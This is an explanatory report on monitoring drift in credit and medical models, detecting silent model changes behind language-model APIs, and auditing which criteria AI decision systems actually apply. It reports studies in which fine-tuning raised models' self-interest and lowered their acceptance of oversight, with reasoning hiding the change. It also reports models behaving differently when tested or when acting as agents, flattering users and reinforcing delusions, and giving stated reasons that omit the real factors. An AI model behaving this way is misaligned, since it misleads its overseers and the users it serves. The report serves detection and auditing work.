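Studies disagree about how often DDM raises false alarms. Oda found that DDM, at its default settings, raised an alarm in 80 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and classed DDM among the cautious ones, which gave few false alarms but were slow to detect changes. ADWIN detected more changes but gave more false alarms, and no detector was best on every measure.

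Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the models whose errors the detectors monitor. On one artificial dataset, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM went an average of 238,456 cases between false alarms when it monitored a simple probability model, but only 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. A bank therefore can't take a detector's false-alarm rate from a published ranking and has to measure it by running the detector on past periods of its own data in which nothing went wrong.

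Oda's own detector is also meant to identify the type of change. It trains one classifier to tell old cases from new ones using inputs alone, and another using inputs and outcomes together. If the first succeeds, the inputs have shifted. If the second does noticeably better than the first, the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. In 40 runs, the detector had no false alarms or misses and always identified the type correctly, though it took 500 to 1,650 cases. Those runs covered only four simple kinds of artificial data, so the result is promising but not yet good evidence about loans or patients.

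### Monitoring subgroups

An overall figure can hide a change in one group. Suppose 90 per cent of a bank's borrowers are in group A and 10 per cent in group B, and the default rate is 4 per cent in both. If the rate falls to 3.8 per cent in A and rises to 5.8 per cent in B, the overall rate is still 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 5.8 = 4 per cent.

Rotalinti and colleagues note that even drift with little effect on safety can cause legal problems if it disadvantages a protected group. These groups are often the hardest to monitor. To detect a rise from 4 to 5 per cent in a group that makes up a tenth of borrowers, the bank needs 6,700 loans from that group, or 67,000 in total, in each period. A lender that doesn't record applicants' ethnicity can't run the check directly.

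Splitting the data into groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a monthly test at the 5 per cent level, the bank should expect one false alarm a month. It can reduce the number by choosing the groups in advance, based on the law and on where the model had little training data, and by pooling several months of data for the smallest groups. Pooling delays detection, so for a small group the bank may also want staff to read individual cases and complaints.

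### Alert, rollback or retraining

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest setting a warning threshold that prompts an investigation and a higher action threshold that prompts an intervention. A fairly large rise in false positives may be acceptable in a screening tool, but a system that decides which patients need urgent care needs much tighter limits on missed cases.

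Investigators can first check whether performance has actually fallen, then look for changes in the population and in measurement, and then examine how people record outcomes. If a hospital adopts a new coding system for diagnoses, for instance, its model may appear to be failing when only the definition of the disease has changed.

*Rollback*, or restoring an earlier version, makes sense when the organisation's own change caused the problem, such as a newly retrained model or a different cut-off. It doesn't help when a recession caused the problem, because the earlier version was also trained on loans made before the recession. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, encourages manufacturers to plan for rollback in *predetermined change control plans*, which describe the updates a manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and how it will reverse any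 that make performance worse.

When several data feeds are faulty, the size of each shift is a poor guide to which repair is most urgent. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important input may damage it badly.

Retraining helps mainly when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. In one of Oda's simulations of a changed rule, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent. When only the inputs had shifted, it used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. While a bank waits for enough recent outcomes to retrain on, it can tighten its cut-off or send borderline applications to staff, and record either step as a change to the approved system.

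## Detecting changed behaviour in language models

Most of a language model's replies have no later outcome to check them against, whereas a bank can eventually compare a credit model's predictions with repayments. An unchanged language model may also answer the same request in different words each time. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the model's behaviour has changed and whether the change matters. Moving a model to different chips may alter the wording of many replies without making any of them worse. But a new version may answer almost everything as before and stop refusing one kind of dangerous request.

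Tests that check whether a model has changed at all are mostly useful to outsiders, who use the model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets other software send it requests. These users can't see whether the provider has fine-tuned the model, swapped it for a cheaper one or *quantised* it (stored its weights with fewer digits to save money).

### Comparing samples of text

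*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies to the same prompts, one from an API and the other from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights or the same API on an earlier date. It measures the distance between the samples with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar replies are within each sample with how similar they are between the two. The kernel, which measures the similarity of two replies, counts the positions at which they have the same *token* (a word or part of a word). For example, "The loan was approved" and "The loan was refused" match in three of four positions.

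The researchers used 25 prompts, with about ten replies to each. In simulations with known changes, such as quantisation, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They then tested 31 *endpoints* (each a model as served by one company) offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

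A flagged endpoint may still work well. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between an endpoint's distance from the reference and the difference between the two's scores on a coding test. Some distances were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Ordinary differences in how a model is served can also trigger a positive result in the test, even when the model itself is the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 requests to several API services and to their own copies of the same models, with every system set to pick the most probable token each time. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of small variations in chips' arithmetic and differences in the providers' algorithms.

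### Watching a single token

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and average each candidate token's log probability. They then compare these averages with those from an earlier period. If two tokens' averages move from −0.10 and −2.50 to −0.13 and −2.30, the mean absolute change is (0.03 + 0.20)/2, or 0.115. They use a permutation test to check whether the change is more than noise.

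The probabilities contain much more information than the text. If a token's probability falls from 90 to 88 per cent, the token will still dominate the text, and a tester would need thousands of replies to notice the change. With log probabilities, the tester can see the fall after a few requests. In tests on altered copies of five open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

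Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, came close to this sensitivity using text alone. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, to its minimum, so that the model should always choose the most probable one. They then looked for short prompts for which the two most probable tokens are almost equally likely, so that tiny variations in the computation make the output alternate between them. Even a small change to the weights can break this near-tie, after which the same token appears every time.

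Suppose a prompt has two tied tokens, each returned half the time. Three requests will all return the same token with probability 1/4, so they will reveal the tie 75 per cent of the time. Three identical outputs to one such prompt are therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. But if the model has not changed, the chance of getting three identical outputs to each of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 per cent.

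The table compares the methods. AUC here is the chance that a changed model produces a larger test result than an unchanged one. The costs are for checking one endpoint every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The last row comes from a later test with more models, so its AUC is only roughly comparable.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text and a reference sample | $146 | 0.67 |
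| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter return | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at minimum temperature, and a suitable prompt, which the researchers found for 78% of 131 endpoints | $2.20 | 0.90 |

Both cheap methods detected changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to track 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model version from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may have been harmless.

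With near-tied prompts, the later team found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. According to a public changelog, one of these changes occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The method does not work when the provider hides a model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

### When only some requests change

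A change may affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. A dishonest provider could also deliberately send some requests to a cheaper model.

Partial changes are very hard to detect with model equality testing. If a share r of the replies comes from a different model, then

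MMD²(mixed sample) = r² × MMD²(complete replacement)

When 20 per cent of replies come from a substitute model, the squared distance between the mixed and original distributions is only 4 per cent of what it would be if all of them did. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a quantised model into those of the original. At a 20 per cent share, the test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20 per cent of the time even when every reply came from the quantised version.

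Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test of whether an API serves the same model as a local copy. The tester sends each prompt to the API once and to the local copy many times. The test scores each reply by how low its tokens sit in the local model's list of likely tokens, then ranks the API's reply among the local ones. If the models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to have any rank, so a cluster of ranks at one end indicates a difference. The test works with ordinary user requests, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. It outperformed model equality testing when only some replies came from a substitute model.

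That advantage disappeared once the tests allowed for legitimate differences between providers, such as their choices of temperature, repetition penalty and default system prompt. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set the thresholds high enough to avoid flagging these choices. Both tests then had zero power to detect 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests.

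Their own method first adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, then counts individual replies that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the switch. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models whose weights are secret, such as GPT or Claude.

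### Regression sets

None of these tests shows whether a change matters. To find out, an operator can run every version on a *regression set*, a fixed collection of test inputs. A shop's set might include questions about refunds, requests for another customer's address, and every request its chatbot has handled badly before.

The total score can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the old and new versions each pass 170 of 200 tests, but the new version fails 12 that the old one passed and passes 12 that the old one failed. Both score 85 per cent, although the outcome has changed for 24 tests, or 12 per cent. If the 12 new failures all concern refunds, the shop has a problem with refunds that the total score doesn't show.

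Some outcomes also change by chance. In an early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To allow for chance, they also put questions to the same version twice. The answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another, according to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the shop's old version gives a different answer to 7 per cent of requests when they are repeated, chance could account for more than half of the 12 per cent.

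Another check is to compare how many requests newly fail and how many newly pass under the new version, because random changes go in both directions about equally often. If 20 newly fail and 8 newly pass, the gap is 12. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √28, or 5.3, so the new version is probably worse.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a user's own regression set. Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with a quantised copy. On a broad test of knowledge, the original scored 78.2 per cent and the copy 77.8. On hard science questions, the copy did better, with 33.2 per cent against 29.6. These results may reassure someone who needs answers to exam questions, but they are little evidence of how the copy would handle refund requests. A provider could also recognise a famous benchmark and answer it with the original model.

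Many requests have no single correct answer, so testers often use another language model as a judge.

### One model name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used this approach to test whether OpenAI's models encourage delusions. The language model Kimi K2 played a troubled or conspiratorial user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply from the OpenAI models for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

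The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run of the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API, "gpt-5-chat-latest", had stayed the same.

The sample is small, and nobody ran the August version twice to see how much its results varied. But GPT-5 graded both sets of replies, and ChatGPT-4o's results in the API barely changed between the two dates. If a difference in procedure had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected both models. OpenAI most likely updated the model behind the name, as the word "latest" suggests it might.

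The models also behaved differently through the API than in the ChatGPT product. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than on the website. An operator therefore needs to run its regression set through the complete product, especially since faults like those in Claude Code may not affect the API.

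Totals can also obscure changes within a conversation. On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often towards the end, when a user might need it more. A regression set of single questions would not detect this difference.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, argues that a behavioural test needs the same checks as a laboratory scale. A scale should give the same reading twice for the same object, measure known weights correctly, and have a stated precision.

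Kaplan tested two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. One set of 180 prompts (30 questions, each worded six ways) tests *self-interest*. A reply counts as aligned if the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another 180 prompts test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contains 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the replies.

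Kaplan then ran a *null test*, in which each version of a model answered every prompt twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so that any difference came from the harmful content. With reasoning on, training only on harmful answers reduced Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest from 96.6 to 84.5 per cent, although none of the training concerned the model's own resources or power. Training on risky financial advice had a similar effect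 on Llama, but its effect on Qwen was small and uncertain.

With 30 questions, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in Qwen's self-interest score when reasoning was on, because nearly all of Qwen's answers were then aligned and varied little. The smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or with Llama, and 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because the judge caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variation and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest.

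Training on correct advice also made Llama and Qwen with reasoning off refuse fewer harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 19 and 31 percentage points, respectively, compared with the original models. Kaplan did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result is tentative. Still, an operator should compare a new version with both the version it approved and a matched harmless update.

### Why an overall score missed the change

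Before the main experiments, Kaplan tried a broader set of prompts covering seven aspects of alignment. Training on entirely harmful data lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so the result is consistent with no overall change.

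Averaging explains most of this. If seven aspects count equally and only two fall, by 18 and 16 points, the overall score falls by 34/7, or about 5 points. That is roughly the margin of error in Kaplan's trial, so the trial could have missed it. The trial also had few prompts for each aspect, so an aspect may have stood out partly by luck. Kaplan therefore wrote new self-interest and oversight questions for the main experiments, where the effect on self-interest was smaller, at 12 points.

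### How reasoning hid the change

Qwen's answers with reasoning on barely changed until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful. The same weights gave very different results with reasoning off. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned self-interest answers and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
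|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

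Measurements inside Qwen supported the results obtained without reasoning. When 75 per cent of the training answers were harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking moved 71 per cent as far as it did when all of them were harmful. Training on correct advice also changed this measure substantially, so the measure alone would not have shown that the change was harmful.

Why reasoning hid the change is not settled. Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly right:

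- The training examples went straight from question to answer, so they may mainly have changed how the model behaves when it answers directly.
- Reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to outweigh the new tendency.
- Reasoning made every version more aligned, which left less room at the top of the scale for differences to show.

The last explanation, a ceiling, can account for only part of the effect, because it could not hide a difference of 30 points. To compare the other two, Kaplan limited how long the model could reason. When 75 per cent of the training examples were harmful, the drop in aligned answers shrank from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with only 256 tokens of it, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with meaningless text, such as a row of dots, reduced the drop from 23 points to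 15. This suggests that having a reasoning phase matters as well as what the model writes in it, but the evidence that meaningless text has an effect is weak. A more direct test would include reasoning in the harmful training examples and check whether the change still stays hidden.

At 75 per cent harmful, the model's written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies, so the model did not appear to be planning to misbehave and then hiding it.

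The procedure may also partly explain the 90 per cent threshold. When the model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. A later experiment cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. There, a drop of about 4 points was already detectable at 75 per cent harmful. The longest reasoning may therefore have led to worse answers, which the main experiment left out.

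Operators often shorten or turn off a model's reasoning to save money. A model that passes a test with reasoning on could fail it after such a change, so Kaplan recommends testing both settings.

### What can distort the results

Random variation causes the most trouble when the behaviour is rare. A tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent with 80 per cent power. Asking the same eight questions 500 times each is not enough, because the result still depends on those eight questions. Readings of the unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a tester who can choose the hardware should run the old and new versions on the same server.

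Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes cancel out if the same judge scores both versions, which is true of a constant bias but not of every error. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of aligned replies and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the true share of aligned replies falls from 96 to 84 per cent, the measured share falls from 91.6 to 81.4, a drop of 10.2 points instead of 12. In Kaplan's medical test, the judge recognised only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful, so the 54 per cent in the table could really be about 70. If the judge's provider updates it between the two tests, even a constant bias may no longer cancel out.

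Human graders are not a perfect standard either. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. The main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed neither more nor less drift than the others. This is some reassurance about accidental changes, but it does not rule out a model that hides a change on purpose. Kaplan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that extra safety training made a model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. An operator that uses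 agents therefore needs to test them on tasks.

Kaplan's models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice that was all harmful and found misaligned answers even with reasoning on. This is consistent with Kaplan's result for training data that was 100 per cent harmful, but they did not test the mixtures at which reasoning hid the change in the smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues tested a commercial product but had no null test. None of these studies shows how often a routine commercial update causes this kind of change.

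An operator that rents a commercial model can still adapt Kaplan's method. It can run its regression set twice on the approved version to measure the noise, then create a known change by adding an instruction to the system prompt, such as "agree with the customer whenever possible". It can apply this instruction to a quarter, then half, then all of the test requests. If the regression set detects the change only when it affects every request, it would probably miss a new version that had become slightly more flattering, as GPT-4o did.

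## Finding the criteria a system actually applies

Drift monitoring compares a system with its own baseline, so it can't reveal an unapproved criterion that the system has applied since its first day. To find one, an auditor has to work out from the system's behaviour which factors affect its decisions and by how much, then compare them with the approved list. The method depends on whether the auditor can only submit test cases, can also edit the system's instructions, or can inspect the model and its training data.

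### Paired tests

In a *paired test*, the auditor submits two versions of a case that differ in one attribute and compares the decisions. The auditor only needs to be able to submit cases and see the results, so an outsider can sometimes run the test without the organisation's help.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications twice, once with a postcode from a rich district and once with one from a poor district, and the decision changes in 80 pairs. In 62 pairs the lender approves only the rich-district version, and in 18 only the poor-district version. The poor postcode therefore lowers the approval rate by (62 − 18)/1,000, or 4.4 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain this imbalance. If the postcode had no consistent effect, the 80 changes would split about evenly, and the two counts would typically differ by about √80, or 9. They actually differ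 by 44, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

If the flips had split 40 to 40, the interpretation would depend on the system. A conventional credit model always gives the same output for the same input, so even one flip proves that the postcode can change a decision. A language model might flip 80 decisions with no change to the application, so the auditor also needs a null test that submits pairs of identical applications.

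The postcode may affect more than the 8 per cent of applicants whose decisions flipped. For example, it could lower everyone's score by ten points but flip only the decisions that were within ten points of the cut-off. The flips also don't show that the lender disadvantages an ethnic group, which depends on who lives in each district, or that the criterion is unapproved, which depends on the list of approved criteria.

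*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated paired tests for seven language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model proposed factors that might matter, and another wrote the paired versions. Two Gemma models approved loans 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English or had a formal tone. Every gender effect the tests detected favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect they detected favoured minorities.

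To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favour or penalise applicants with certain attributes. The tests found 34 of the 40 planted criteria and correctly identified whether each of those 34 helped or hurt an applicant. But the method can find only factors that a person or model has proposed for testing. Arcuschin and colleagues describe each detected factor as a "candidate for downstream audit, not as a finding of discrimination", because some may be legitimate.

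### Recovering weights with regression

Paired tests show whether an attribute matters. To compare many attributes, an auditor can run a *factorial experiment*, which tests every combination of their values, and fit a regression to the scores:

score = b₀ + Σ bₖxₖ

Here xₖ is the value of attribute k, bₖ is the weight the system appears to give it, and b₀ is the score when every xₖ is zero. Suppose an employer approved a weight of 3 for relevant experience and never mentioned career breaks. The auditor submits four candidates who differ only in these two attributes.

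| Relevant experience | Career break | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5 |
| No | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | 4.5 |

The equation 5 + 3 × experience − 0.5 × break fits all four scores, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The weight on experience matches the approved one, but the weight on career breaks should be zero, so career breaks are an unapproved criterion. If the last score were 3.5, a break would lower the score by 0.5 points for experienced candidates and 1.5 for inexperienced ones. The equation would show only the average drop of 1 point, unless the auditor added a term for the combination of experience and a break.

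This method requires submitting many invented cases, since ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 combinations. It works best if the auditor can see scores, though a *logistic regression*, which predicts the probability of each decision, can recover relative weights from decisions alone. The weights summarise the model's behaviour, not its internal computation, as *JudgeProfile* (2026) notes of its own regressions on language models that judge answers. In that study, weights fitted to two halves of one judge's decisions agreed closely, but weights differed noticeably between judges. An organisation that changes its model therefore has to measure the weights again.

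*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The researchers paired 10,800 invented profiles of software developers with 16 project briefs and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model the marketplace uses, to rate each freelancer's chance of being hired from 0 to 10. The model scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times, and the score varied in only 2.48 per cent of them. The table gives the effect of each departure from an ideal profile and compares it with what the client had asked for.

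| Departure from the ideal profile | Effect on score | In the client's brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 | Yes |
| No record on the marketplace | −1.2 | No |
| Only distantly related skills | −0.7 | Yes |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 | Yes |
| Daily rate above or below the client's €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 | The brief gives the rate but doesn't object to a lower one |
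| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 | No |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | About 0 | No |

The equation explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much as if it were adding up points. Some clients would welcome the weight it gave to reputation, but a new freelancer loses more for having no record than for lacking the requested skills. The penalty for charging less than the client offered is harder to defend. In its explanations, the model treated a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience, although the profile already stated how much experience the freelancer had.

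Names had a near-zero effect on average, but they slightly changed the effects of other attributes. An Arabic-sounding name made the penalty for having no record 0.07 points larger and the penalty for too little experience 0.07 points smaller. In a second experiment on copywriters, women scored significantly lower on average. When the model had to rank three developers instead of scoring them one by one, experience and reputation counted for less, while skills, names and education counted for more.

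### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* divides a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. One common method, SHAP, gives each input a share equal to how much the prediction changes when that input becomes known, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

Suppose a credit model's average predicted risk is 4 per cent and its prediction for one applicant is 9 per cent. The prediction is 6 per cent when only the applicant's income is known and 5 per cent when only the postcode is known. Income adds 2 points if it comes first (from 4 to 6) and 4 points if it comes second (from 5 to 9), so its share is the average of the two, 3 points. The postcode adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2 points. The shares add up to the 5-point gap between this applicant and the average.

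The auditor needs to be able to run the model on many altered versions of a case. The result can help explain one refusal, but it depends on how the software fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. If it picks incomes at random, it may create implausible applicants. If it picks incomes typical of the applicant's postcode, the postcode can get a share of the attribution even when the model ignores it, because knowing the postcode changes the likely income. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that reading the shares as causes often requires further assumptions. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can also build a model that misleads SHAP and a similar method, LIME.

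### Removing one instruction at a time

An auditor who can edit a system's rules or prompt can remove one line, rerun the same cases and see which decisions change, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's prompt. If a decision stays the same, the line was not necessary for it.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, investigated why several models favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt included a description of Meta's company culture. They suspected that the description's phrases about diversity were the cause, but when they removed them, the preference remained about as strong.

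Removing one line at a time can miss a cause if two lines have the same effect. If either of two rules is enough to make a system reject people with career breaks, removing only one changes nothing. The auditor then has to remove lines in pairs, and a ten-line prompt has 45 pairs. If the behaviour persists without the prompt, its source is probably the model's weights, which this method can't examine. OpenAI found the source of its models' references to goblins by auditing the reward signals used in training, which an outsider could not have done.

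### Résumé screening and the decision format

A system can also give too little weight to a criterion that the organisation approved. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better by design. They used language models to write résumés for 186 real job adverts, each with exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared the pairs and could decline to choose. The ranges in the table cover résumés written by two models.

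| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For most models, more than 80 per cent of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reviews the pair. When the résumés of equally qualified candidates indicated race or gender, most of the models made the opposite error, picking one candidate without a relevant reason in more than 10 per cent of cases. When the résumés gave race and gender explicitly, for instance through an award, the models picked White men less often than the other groups.

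Roy, Majumdar and Deb found in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) that the format of the decision also changes such results. They wrote 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, 210 in all, again adding or removing known qualifications. Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | Least sensitive to changes in qualifications |
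| Score from 1 to 5 | More sensitive |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Most sensitive, but the cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting ranged from 53 to 73 |
| Checklist of qualifications | Detected between 26 and 87 per cent of missing required qualifications, depending on the model |
| Choice between two résumés | All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second |
| Ranking of four résumés | The strongest did best when it came last |

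For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. The model still shortlisted every version every time, so an auditor who saw only the shortlist might wrongly conclude that it ignored those qualifications.

The same thing happened when Roy and colleagues compared the weights of individual qualifications. Required qualifications had detectably different effects on the score in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but on the shortlisting decision in only 15. When an employer lists its requirements without ranking them, such differences are a form of silent value completion. To find the criteria that affect real candidates, an auditor has to test the format the employer uses, including the cut-off and the order of the résumés.

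### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Models often give the wrong answer when asked for their criteria, although asking is much easier than inferring the criteria from their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between invented drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones. But the attribute that a model named as most important matched the regression's most influential attribute only 61.0 per cent of the time.

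The regression could have been wrong rather than the model, and some of the disagreement came from cases in which two attributes had almost equal influence. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases in which the regression and the model named different attributes, and removed information about one attribute at a time. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's.

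Explanations can also omit a factor. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing only the signal of race or gender flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. In a loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Castleman and colleagues found that models justified choosing between equal candidates by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

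A likely reason is that a model can write a plausible justification for either decision, and that justification need not include every factor that affected the result. Auditors can still use stated reasons to decide what to test. If a model writes that a low daily rate suggests inexperience, an auditor can vary the rate and measure the effect. But the absence of religion from a model's stated reasons is little evidence that religion has no influence.

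### Correlated inputs and artificial cases

One objection to these methods is that attributes occur together in real life. If nearly everyone with a career break in a lender's or employer's records also works part-time, a regression on past decisions can't separate the two. A penalty of 1 point for breaks, 1 point for part-time work, or half a point for each would fit the decisions equally well. Factorial experiments solve this by varying each attribute independently, but they may produce combinations that few real people have, and a system's responses to those may be poor evidence of how it usually decides.

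A change intended to alter one attribute can also alter others. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, and several models preferred candidates from historically Black colleges. The college might have signalled prestige or region instead of race. To test this, the researchers used a separate dataset to find the patterns inside the open-weight models that distinguished Black from White names, then neutralised those patterns. The preference for those colleges mostly fell below 2.5 per cent, which suggests that the models had inferred race. This check requires access to the model's internal activity. An auditor with less access can have reviewers reject pairs of inputs that differ in more than the intended attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer and discarded 42 per cent of the proposed factors.

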